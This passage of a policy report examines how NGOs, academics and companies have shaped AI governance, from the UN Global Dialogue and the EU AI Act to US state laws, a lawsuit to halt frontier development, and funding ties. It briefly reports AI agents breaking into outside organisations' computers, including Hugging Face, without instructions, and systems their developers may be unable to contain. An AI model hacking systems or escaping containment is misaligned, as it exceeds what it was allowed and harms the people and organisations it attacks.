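The best candidate for a success by outside groups is children's rights. According to CRIN's *The inaugural Global Dialogue on AI Governance must deliver for children*, the children's rights organisation joined more than 100 others in urging governments to adopt ten recommendations. At the Global Dialogue, states and UN agencies launched a coalition on children's rights and AI. 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit* presents this as following from the campaign 5Rights had led, but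 that is the campaign's own account, and there were other causes. G7 leaders had called for a safer digital space for minors in June, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed a pledge on child safety in his opening speech. Campaigns often work when, as here, powerful people already support what they ask for.

Company executives had much better access to heads of government that summer than an NGO with a three-minute slot in a plenary session. In June, France invited the heads of AI companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral to a working lunch with G7 leaders. The day after the Dialogue ended, a new AI for Good Global Commission met in the same city. Tanner and colleagues say it brings heads of state and UN agencies together with executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft.

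### Two scientific reports

Academics have had much more control over the scientific reports that inform these meetings. Resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty members serve in a personal capacity for three years and must disclose conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied through an open call. After an independent review, the Secretary-General proposed forty, balanced by gender and region, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel.

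The panel had about three months to write its first report, which it presented in Geneva. Its task was to assess existing research, so it ran no tests of its own and had no power to make a company open its models. The report found that the length of software task AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe mental health harm. It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument and found them largely voluntary and concentrated in companies, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

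The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. This makes it harder for a government to dismiss the report as lobbying, but it leaves diplomats free to accept every finding and do nothing. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora complain that the scientists and diplomats work on separate tracks, and want a formal way for the panel's evidence to enter the negotiations before the next Dialogue in May 2027. Some academics also doubt that the panel is independent. In July, Virginia Dignum, who had served on the EU's expert group on AI ethics, and four colleagues argued that the first report does not establish the panel's independence.

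The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel's report. Governments commissioned it at Bletchley, and Bengio chairs it too. He and about a hundred other experts published an interim version before the Seoul summit and full editions before the Paris and Delhi summits. Some thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated advisers, but the experts who wrote it had the final say over its content. It covers only general-purpose AI, its risks and ways to reduce them, whereas the UN panel also deals with the economy, the environment, culture and the benefits of AI. Neither report recommends particular policies.

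The Safety Report's longer history makes its influence easier to trace. Tanner and colleagues summarise a July discussion in which participants said that California's rules on reporting AI incidents drew partly on the report, and that its risk categories appear in Chinese AI law. The remarks are anonymous, and they don't show that either government would have legislated differently without the report. Still, they suggest that academics may have had more effect by giving legislators concepts than any NGO had by speaking at a summit.

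Both reports come close to giving academics a share in the decision, but only over what counts as established evidence. Both also depend heavily on Bengio, who leads them. He is among the most cited scientists alive and an outspoken advocate of caution about advanced AI, so anyone who thinks he exaggerates the danger will have the same objection to both reports.

### States that want governments to decide

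China and Russia have argued for years that states should make the final decisions about the internet. China's 2023 initiative on AI governance emphasises national sovereignty and supports a new institution within the UN framework. China has since promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose members would be states. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in July 2026. Russia has been more open about excluding outside groups, and in 2022 it blocked more than two dozen companies and NGOs from a UN working group on cybersecurity. Ukraine blocked several Russian organisations in return.

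Their main reason is sovereignty. Only a government can commit its country to a rule, and it then has to enforce that rule. An authoritarian state also has an obvious motive to keep its critics from speaking, but the sovereignty argument doesn't depend on that motive.

Developing countries have a better reason, which is equality. In the General Assembly, Malawi has the same vote as the United States. In an open forum, rich countries' companies, universities and NGOs can send more people and stay longer, so widening participation could make poor countries' governments less influential. Many of the states that pushed for the Dialogue valued the UN as the one place where every country can take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. This concern doesn't in itself justify excluding outside groups, and plenty of those states accept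 them as speakers.

The origin of the submissions in Geneva weakens the worry about Western dominance, at least for written comments, which cost little to send. Attending in person is harder. The five coalitions asked for help with visas, and Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want a trust fund, like the one for the UN's climate panel, to pay for governments, researchers and civil society groups that can't afford to come. Such a fund would give developing countries less reason to see open participation as a threat.

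The United States has a different objection. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that his government rejected any attempt by international bodies to control AI centrally. Aneja and Gupta describe the country as absent from Geneva, but a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, spoke there about growth and the adoption of AI. Washington would rather make its own arrangements with its own companies than have states decide together, and excluding NGOs from a UN process wouldn't make it more acceptable to the US government.

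The next round of the Geneva process gives states the more important job. Its two new chairs, the UN ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must hold "intergovernmental consultations" to reach common understandings on priorities for governing AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). The result will go into a UN review of digital cooperation in September 2027. Outside groups can speak at the Dialogue in New York in May 2027, but they will have to persuade a government to propose any wording they want in the agreed text.

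## How much influence have outside groups had on binding rules?

Outside groups have changed enforceable AI rules more often than they have changed summit declarations, mostly by persuading people who could vote on the rules. Taking part in drafting helped less than one might expect. The evidence is incomplete because a published amendment shows which legislator proposed a clause but not who persuaded them to propose it.

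### The EU AI Act

The clearest case is the duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The European Commission received more than 1,200 responses to a consultation before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal put most duties on the companies that build high-risk AI systems and few on the organisations that use them, such as welfare offices and banks. That November, more than a hundred civil society groups published a joint statement, coordinated by the network European Digital Rights. Among other things, they wanted organisations to assess how a high-risk system would affect people's rights before switching it on.

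In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a version of the AI Act that required nearly every organisation using a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights and, as far as possible, to involve representatives of the people affected. The member states' version had no such duty. More than a hundred academics publicly appealed to the negotiators to keep it, and a narrower version survived as Article 27. It applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that uses AI to sort job applications is exempt. Article 27 doesn't require organisations to involve affected people, and the law's non-binding preamble mentions this only as something they "could" do.

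Civil society worked through Parliament to win a legal duty that the Commission had not proposed, but the duty then lost much of its scope. The Commission's own formal consultation had produced no comparable duty.

Parliament expanded the Act's prohibitions to cover emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime. These additions survived with some exceptions. Parliament also voted to ban live facial recognition in public places outright, but governments insisted on exceptions for the police. They also kept military and national security uses outside the law. Campaigners lost to governments on these points, and companies played little part in the outcome.

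Companies had more at stake in a clause that lets a developer decide its own system is not high-risk, even if it belongs to a listed category such as recruitment. In autumn 2023, civil society groups campaigned to remove the clause and failed. As a partial safeguard, a developer that uses the clause must register the system in a public EU database.

Some of these gains have since been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. In May 2026 Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk uses, along with the impact assessments, from August 2026 to December 2027. They kept the registration duty, which the Commission had wanted to drop and civil society groups had defended. They also agreed to ban AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. A few months earlier, users of xAI's chatbot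 Grok had caused an international scandal by making such images of women and children. Campaigners had wanted a ban for years, but the scandal probably did more to persuade governments than any submission.

### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gave outside groups a more formal role. The code adds detail to the AI Act's broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes it as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared in a "multi-stakeholder process". The Act did not require such a process. It says only that the AI Office may encourage stakeholders to take part, as EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, points out.

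The Commission appointed thirteen experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Most were academics, including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, asking for comments after each, and the final text followed in July. Euronews (2025) reported about 1,000 participants, while *Delayed, Yet Full of Promise* (Gil Gasiola, 2025) gives more than 1,400. By a third count, nearly 400 organisations were approved.

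That count comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl based on leaked lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. The two campaign groups found that model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, and that the other 350 or so organisations could not attend them. Fifteen of the companies on the reported invitation list, nearly half, were American. The other participants were promised the minutes but never received them.

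Civil society groups took part mainly through crowded online meetings. They had to submit questions beforehand through an app where others could upvote them, and they could not unmute themselves. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, said participants could react to speakers only with emojis. Sometimes the deadline for requesting a speaking slot passed before anyone had seen the document under discussion. The secretary-general of the European Writers' Council could not get a full list of participants, so she wrote down names from the screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies.

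Industry saw the process differently. Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, described the working groups as led by members of civil society and warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". Google was right about the numbers, but model developers had their own workshops, so they needed less support in the main meetings. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, in which the Commission included civil society when it didn't have to and gave the companies direct access in return.

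Talking to developers separately made sense, since only they could tell the chairs whether a proposed test was feasible. Keeping the minutes from everyone else is harder to defend. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission again gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of drafting.

The drafts show where the text moved. The wording for the second and third drafts below comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's comparison.

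| Passage | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk, which developers must assess | A risk "for potential consideration" | Not on the fixed list, but developers must look for further systemic risks |
| Datasets from third parties | Copyright "due diligence" | "Reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | No separate measure |
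| Copyright infringement by the model | Prohibition on infringing uses | "Reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technical safeguards against infringing output, and terms of use that forbid it |

Google and Microsoft had both used identical wording to ask for the change on discrimination. This is about the closest link in the record between a lobbying paper and a clause, though it doesn't prove that the chairs acted because of the lobbying. According to a summary by Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, the drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer doesn't know about, so the businesses that build products on it should answer for human rights violations. This argument is reasonable for some harms, such as a biased recruitment tool, but it is weaker when the bias comes from the model itself, because a small business that rents the model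 can't retrain it.

The third draft provoked the strongest protests. In 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), participants told the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that the Code could not abandon fundamental rights and protections for children. They objected that the draft made it voluntary to address the risks of child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. The Commission finally held a workshop just for civil society, but van der Geest said participants were told that only minor changes were still possible.

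The final text nevertheless restored some protection for fundamental rights. It makes developers assess four risks in every case: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Fundamental rights are still missing from that list, but developers must also identify other systemic risks the model could create, and consider fundamental rights when they do. According to IAPP, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the AI Act, said members of Parliament had secured the provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He also said developers had won important concessions. He had an interest in claiming credit, but his account fits the timing. Civil society had been objecting to the treatment of fundamental rights since the second draft, and the text improved only after the legislators who wrote the Act joined in.

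Campaigners and academics worried about catastrophic risk did much better than human rights groups, since the mandatory list covers most of the catastrophes they feared. They had an advantage because several of the people writing the Code shared their concerns. Thirteen independent experts drafted the text, while hundreds of organisations were only consulted.

The companies' power to refuse to sign the Code gave them more influence than access alone. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies' signatures the Code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the AI Act, but has to show its compliance in some other way.

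Corporate Europe Observatory also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead consultant, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Insiders said that the consultants organised meetings and sometimes summarised written comments for the drafters. This could have allowed them to leave out awkward comments, though nobody has shown that they did. The Commission did not answer the two groups' questions before they published. The groups took the matter to the European Ombudswoman in June 2025, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

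### European technical standards

For high-risk systems, much of the detail will come from technical standards. The AI Act requires such a system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and "sufficiently representative" training data, but it doesn't specify what those words mean in practice for products such as software that reads medical scans. The Commission has asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that do, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is drafting them. Once the Commission publishes a reference to one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. Companies may comply in other ways, but few will want to, because they would have to show for themselves that they meet the requirement.

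So the people on JTC 21 decide a good deal of what the law requires. They come mostly through national standards bodies, which hold the votes, and their employers usually pay for their time. A developer can assign an engineer to several years of meetings much more easily than a charity can. In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory published a count of 143 members, of whom 55 percent worked for companies or consultancies and 9 percent represented civil society. The count comes from a campaign group, and consultants don't always speak for developers, but reclassifying a few people wouldn't remove such a large imbalance.

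European law gives some outside groups a formal place in standard-setting. ANEC, which represents consumers, and the European Trade Union Confederation can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they have no vote. They are consulted and sometimes share in the drafting, since an expert who brings good wording may see it adopted. Much of the work, such as deciding how to log a system's errors, suits engineers. But the people writing a standard on bias also have to decide how much difference in error rates between men and women is acceptable, which is a political decision that no legislature will vote on.

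The committee has also affected when the law applies. It missed the Commission's April 2025 deadline, and the Commission gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Blaming companies alone for this would be unfair, because standards committees work by consensus and are slow even when everyone is trying.

### The Council of Europe convention

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, adopted the Framework Convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on AI. Civil society groups were observers on the committee that negotiated it. In January 2023 the committee moved the drafting to a group made up only of states that might join the treaty. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States, which was taking part as a non-member, had asked for this because it didn't want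 to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. Observers could still comment at the full committee's sessions, after the states had worked out a text.

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The EU wanted it to, while the United States and several other countries wanted it to cover mainly public authorities. In early 2024, civil society groups published an open letter asking for the treaty to cover companies and public authorities equally. Under the final text, states must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each state chooses whether to apply the same obligations or to take "other appropriate measures". National security activities are exempt.

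Outside groups lost because the United States could stay out of the treaty if it disliked the terms, much as AI companies could refuse to sign the Code. The secrecy of the drafting was probably not decisive, since these groups knew what the argument was about, made their case in public, and had the EU on their side in the negotiations. Closed drafting did make it harder for them to answer particular proposals in time and to show voters at home which government had made each one. The United States signed the convention in September 2024 but has not ratified it, so the concession has achieved very little.

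### State laws in California and New York

The advocacy groups Encode AI, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project backed California's SB 53 from the start. But the bill Senator Scott Wiener introduced in early 2025 dealt mainly with whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster. Wiener had become more cautious after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

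After that veto, Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Jennifer Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, to lead a working group on frontier AI. Their June 2025 report recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and that the state set up an incident-reporting system. In July, Wiener added disclosure and incident-reporting duties to SB 53 and cited the report. This is the best-documented case of academics influencing a frontier AI law. Newsom, whose signature the bill needed, had given them a formal role.

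The July version of SB 53 also required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote in September. Outside groups won disclosure and incident reporting but lost independent checks on what companies disclose. The law does protect employees who report catastrophic risks, so outsiders have some chance of hearing about problems if an employee is willing to speak.

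In New York, campaigners got a stronger bill through the legislature, but the governor then weakened it. The RAISE Act, sponsored by Assemblyman Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, passed in June 2025. It prohibited developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul for changes, while more than 150 parents wrote to ask her not to change it. She signed it that December after legislators agreed to bring it much closer to California's law. The changes removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Developers still have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

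These two laws suggest that a friendly legislator is enough to get a clause into a bill but not to keep it there. Both governors had a veto and wanted to keep the industry in their state.

### The three federal proposals

Congress has passed nothing comparable, but its proposals have changed a lot in six months. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act and invited comments from stakeholders, experts and the public, according to Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, and one safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal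 to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* reported that Ted Lieu, a senior House Democrat, also opposed it.

In July the two sponsors and Republican Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill on frontier models. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, under uniform national standards meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

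On 16 September, twenty organisations and five individuals sent Senate leaders a letter with three minimum demands, which the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published (ARI, 2026). The signatories included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, the Center for AI Safety's political arm, two of the groups behind SB 53, and Bores. By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals before it, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. None would override stronger state laws.

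| What the letter asked for | Revised FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | MONITOR Act (Schiff) | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding safety standards set by government | No | Government approval before release | Yes |
| Mandatory independent evaluation | By independent verification organisations | By independent verification organisations | By government evaluators inside the companies |
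| Stronger state laws stay in force | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The SAFE AI Act matches the letter well, especially on state laws, where the June draft had taken the opposite position, but the letter may not have caused the match. AI agents had hacked outside organisations over the summer, and in November the Democrats, who had already objected to the June draft, won back control of Congress. The groups probably helped by having precise demands ready when legislators wanted something to propose. The Act also goes well beyond the letter, since it would let a government agency limit how fast a developer's models improve.

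Companies also suggest wording for laws. In October *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the July version of the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model harder. AI safety advocates widely criticised the draft, which they could do only because someone had leaked it.

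None of the three proposals is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. Trump could also veto any of the three proposals.

### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

Some groups have gone to court rather than wait for Congress. On 12 November 2026, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, filing a *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The plaintiffs were Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, Public Citizen and The Alliance for Secure AI, the last two of which had signed the September letter to the Senate.

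California nonprofits want a judge to stop AI companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously researching such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). No U.S. regulator has publicly ordered limits this broad.

California's Unfair Competition Law lets a private party ask a court to stop a business practice that is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices that the suit challenges:

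- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- trying to build AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence
- putting advanced systems into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- releasing systems that break into other people's computers
- releasing systems that their developers may be unable to contain

The plaintiffs also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, a harm to the health or comfort of the community at large.

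Much of the complaint's evidence comes from the companies. It quotes Dario Amodei's estimate that there is a 25 percent chance of AI going "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in its stock-market filing, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. These statements show that the companies take the danger seriously, but a judge will want proof that their current conduct breaks the law. The hacking incidents are better evidence of that, because breaking into computers is already illegal. However, whether a company is liable for what its agents do without instructions is a new question.

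The plaintiffs must also show that they have the right to sue. Since 2004, California has required private plaintiffs under this law to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court accepted that an organisation can meet this test by spending staff time countering the practice it complains about. This explains why the four groups say, as Swenson (2026) reports in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, that they had to divert resources from other work. Even if the court lets them sue, it may decide that halting an industry is a job for legislators.

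By 13 November no judge had ruled and no defendant had filed a response. Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow AI down. A company could therefore be sued for agreeing to slow down as well as for refusing to.

State governments have made similar requests and are in a better legal position, because an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf. Florida sued OpenAI in June over harm to children, and in September asked the judge to bar it from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued in October, seeking to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. After Florida's September request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Claims Journal's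 *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). No court had ordered the pause, since Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, and the company's own security incidents may better explain it.

If a judge lets the case go forward, the four non-profits can demand internal documents and question executives under oath. Outside groups had no such right in Brussels, Strasbourg or Sacramento. Even if the non-profits lose, they could learn something they have not learned from any consultation.

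## How independent and representative are the outside groups?

Politicians listen to academics and NGOs partly because these groups have no AI model to sell. But many academics rely on AI companies for grants, computing time or access to models, and many NGOs depend on donations from a few people who made their fortunes in technology. Even an independent group may represent only a small part of the public.

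### Industry money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, searched the websites and CVs of the 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for ties to 14 large technology companies. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and disclosed enough to be classified, 19 (58 percent) had received a grant or award from one of the companies. Including student fellowships and past jobs or internships raised the figure to 32 (97 percent).

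The 97 percent figure excludes 16 ethics researchers whose CVs lacked enough information, and it counts an old internship the same as a current grant. The four elite universities in the sample may also attract more corporate money than most. Professors who worked on AI in general had direct funding at the same rate as the ethicists, 58 percent, so these figures are not evidence that companies were singling them out.

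A later, larger study, *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025), analysed the funding acknowledgements in about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Industry funded about 4 percent of the papers in 2016, 11 percent in 2020 and 9 percent in 2022, the last year covered. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half. Industry's share is smaller than the Toronto study might suggest, but 12 percent of the papers it funded became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding.

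Acknowledgements also leave out many industry ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) checked 295 papers on social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals against public records. Half had an author with a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that fell under the journal's disclosure rules, but fewer than half of those papers disclosed it. A third of the academic editors had ties too. The study did not cover frontier AI research, but two of the four companies build frontier models, and many of the same journals publish on both subjects.

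Some people also hold posts at both AI companies and outside groups. From 2015 to 2019, all but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had an organiser who worked or had recently worked for a large technology company. The steering committee of Stanford's AI Index, which governments and journalists often cite, includes experts from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Fudan University. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still reported that the most capable AI systems are also the least transparent.

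Timnit Gebru's career shows that the effect of a company job on a researcher's independence can be hard to predict. She helped expose errors in Microsoft's gender-guessing product while she was working there. Two years later she lost her job at Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation.

### How money can shape research without instructions

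A funder can shape a field without telling anyone what to write, by choosing which researchers to fund. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this industrial selection. Suppose ten honest researchers study the harm a chatbot does. Five look at how people use it and five at how the company designed it, and the company funds only the first five. Nobody changes their mind, but the funded researchers can hire more students and publish more papers. They get the senior jobs, then review other people's papers and train the next generation. After fifteen years, most of the literature is about how users behave.

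Something like this happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded and promoted researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective. Some of those researchers became leaders of their field. In 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs made patients more likely to die.

Counting funded researchers cannot show that selection has happened in AI, because a company may simply be funding good people. A difference in topics or results between funded and unfunded work would be better evidence, especially if it appeared between researchers who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly lost it. The funder's records of what it turned down would be the best evidence. Historians know from internal documents, released because of lawsuits, that the tobacco industry's lawyers refused to fund proposals that treated smoking as dangerous. Abdalla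 and Abdalla had no such documents and made no claim about the technology companies' intentions.

In the 2026 study of social media research, papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share false news and rare in work on how the platforms behave. The researchers say they cannot prove that funding caused this difference. Scientists who already wanted to study users may have gone to the companies for data.

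### Computing power and access to models

Lack of equipment limits academics as well. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processors at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for cloud computing. Companies train frontier models on tens of thousands of processors. Legal scholars don't need processors for their work, and computer scientists can learn a good deal by questioning a public chatbot, but neither group can repeat a company's training run to check its safety claims.

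*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that more hardware would help more than moving researchers into companies. Papers that used more computing power got more citations, but there was no strong link between computing power and whether the work was academic or industrial. The American government shares computing power through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, whose pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years. In September 2026 the scheme got $35 million for a permanent operations centre. Such schemes tend to benefit most the universities that already do the most research, which supplied 71 percent of the users of the country's shared computing between 2014 and 2023.

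Companies also give academics access to their models. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes, six of them run by AI companies. Nine specified who could apply, but six of the ten did not specify how long access would last. A researcher who doesn't know when a company might withdraw access has a reason to avoid annoying it. Universities can be an obstacle too. Lavinda won a 25-seat workspace and asked the university's IT department for the approval its policy required. Eighteen days later, Lavinda had a ticket number but no answer. This is one researcher's experience, but the delay was unrelated to any company's wishes.

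Most of these programmes let scientists use a finished model in their work, but that access is not enough to examine the model itself.

### Who pays the NGOs

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is one of the largest funders of work on AI safety. Nearly all of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group. It also has old ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who led it at the time, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and now works at Anthropic.

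When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI called in Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes Redwood as one of two key outfits. Coefficient helped to start Redwood and still finances it, so the same donor can be paying people who warn about a danger, people who propose rules for it, and people a company calls when something goes wrong.

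Critics say this money steers policy. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy had funded a programme that placed fellows in congressional offices working on AI. The critics it quoted feared that the fellows were directing Congress towards speculative catastrophes and rules that would suit the leading companies. Open Philanthropy replied that it had taken no active part in choosing or placing the fellows. Groups that accept such grants often add that they held their views before the money arrived. That is probably true, but it is also consistent with industrial selection, in which a donor changes the debate without corrupting anyone, by funding people who already agree with him and so increasing their numbers.

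Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* discusses how much of the money AI safety groups might receive. Until the employees sell their shares, the size of their gifts depends on Anthropic's share price, so a non-profit campaigning to halt frontier development would be asking them to support something that would shrink their donations. The employees disagree with one another, though, and some may fund such a campaign anyway.

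Groups that worry more about present harms also have wealthy funders. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, has committed $500 million to curbing AI developers' influence, Pollard reported for the Associated Press. One of its leading members, the Omidyar Network, is funded by eBay's founder. Groups can raise money for advocacy more easily than for testing. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) found no sign that Humanity AI or two similar funders made independent evaluation of AI systems a condition of their grants.

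Some groups take money directly from the companies. *Regulating Reality* (2025), by an employee of the Partnership on AI, discloses that the Partnership treats its main corporate funding as unearmarked gifts to keep donors from influencing particular programmes. A company therefore cannot pay for a particular paper, but it can still stop giving.

Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a study of how countries could make their AI rules compatible. The report discloses this funding and states that its authors have no conflicts of interest. Yet one of the four worked for Armilla AI, which sells assessments and insurance for AI systems, and the report recommends unifying the rules through a layer of certification and assurance. The recommendation may well be right, but a reader who checked only for Google's money would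 have missed this more specific interest.

### Subpoenas to critics

In July 2025 OpenAI announced a $50 million fund for non-profits. The next month a man brought a subpoena from the company to the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, which monitors AI companies (Field, 2025, *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*). The subpoena demanded evidence for OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure. At least seven non-profits that had criticised OpenAI received such subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

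OpenAI suspected that competitors were secretly paying its critics. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* reports that OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, pointed out that one of the critics, Encode, had taken Musk's side in the case. Encode and The Midas Project denied that Musk funded them.

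It is reasonable to ask who funds a campaign group, and the answer matters as much as it does for a professor with a Google grant. But OpenAI asked for much more. Johnston said it wanted all his organisation's communications about the company with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder. A list of donors would have shown whether Musk was funding the group, but Johnston's conversations with reporters would not. Such requests may also deter former employees from writing to critics, for fear that the company will read their emails.

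Encode had three full-time staff at the time. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, called the episode the most stressful period of his working life, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*. Some people at OpenAI also objected. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

The subpoenas did not stop SB 53, which Encode was backing. Johnston said they hurt The Midas Project, because insurers refused to cover it after reading the news stories. This may have deterred other people from starting watchdog groups, but nobody can count how many.

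### Who is missing, and the case of Ghana

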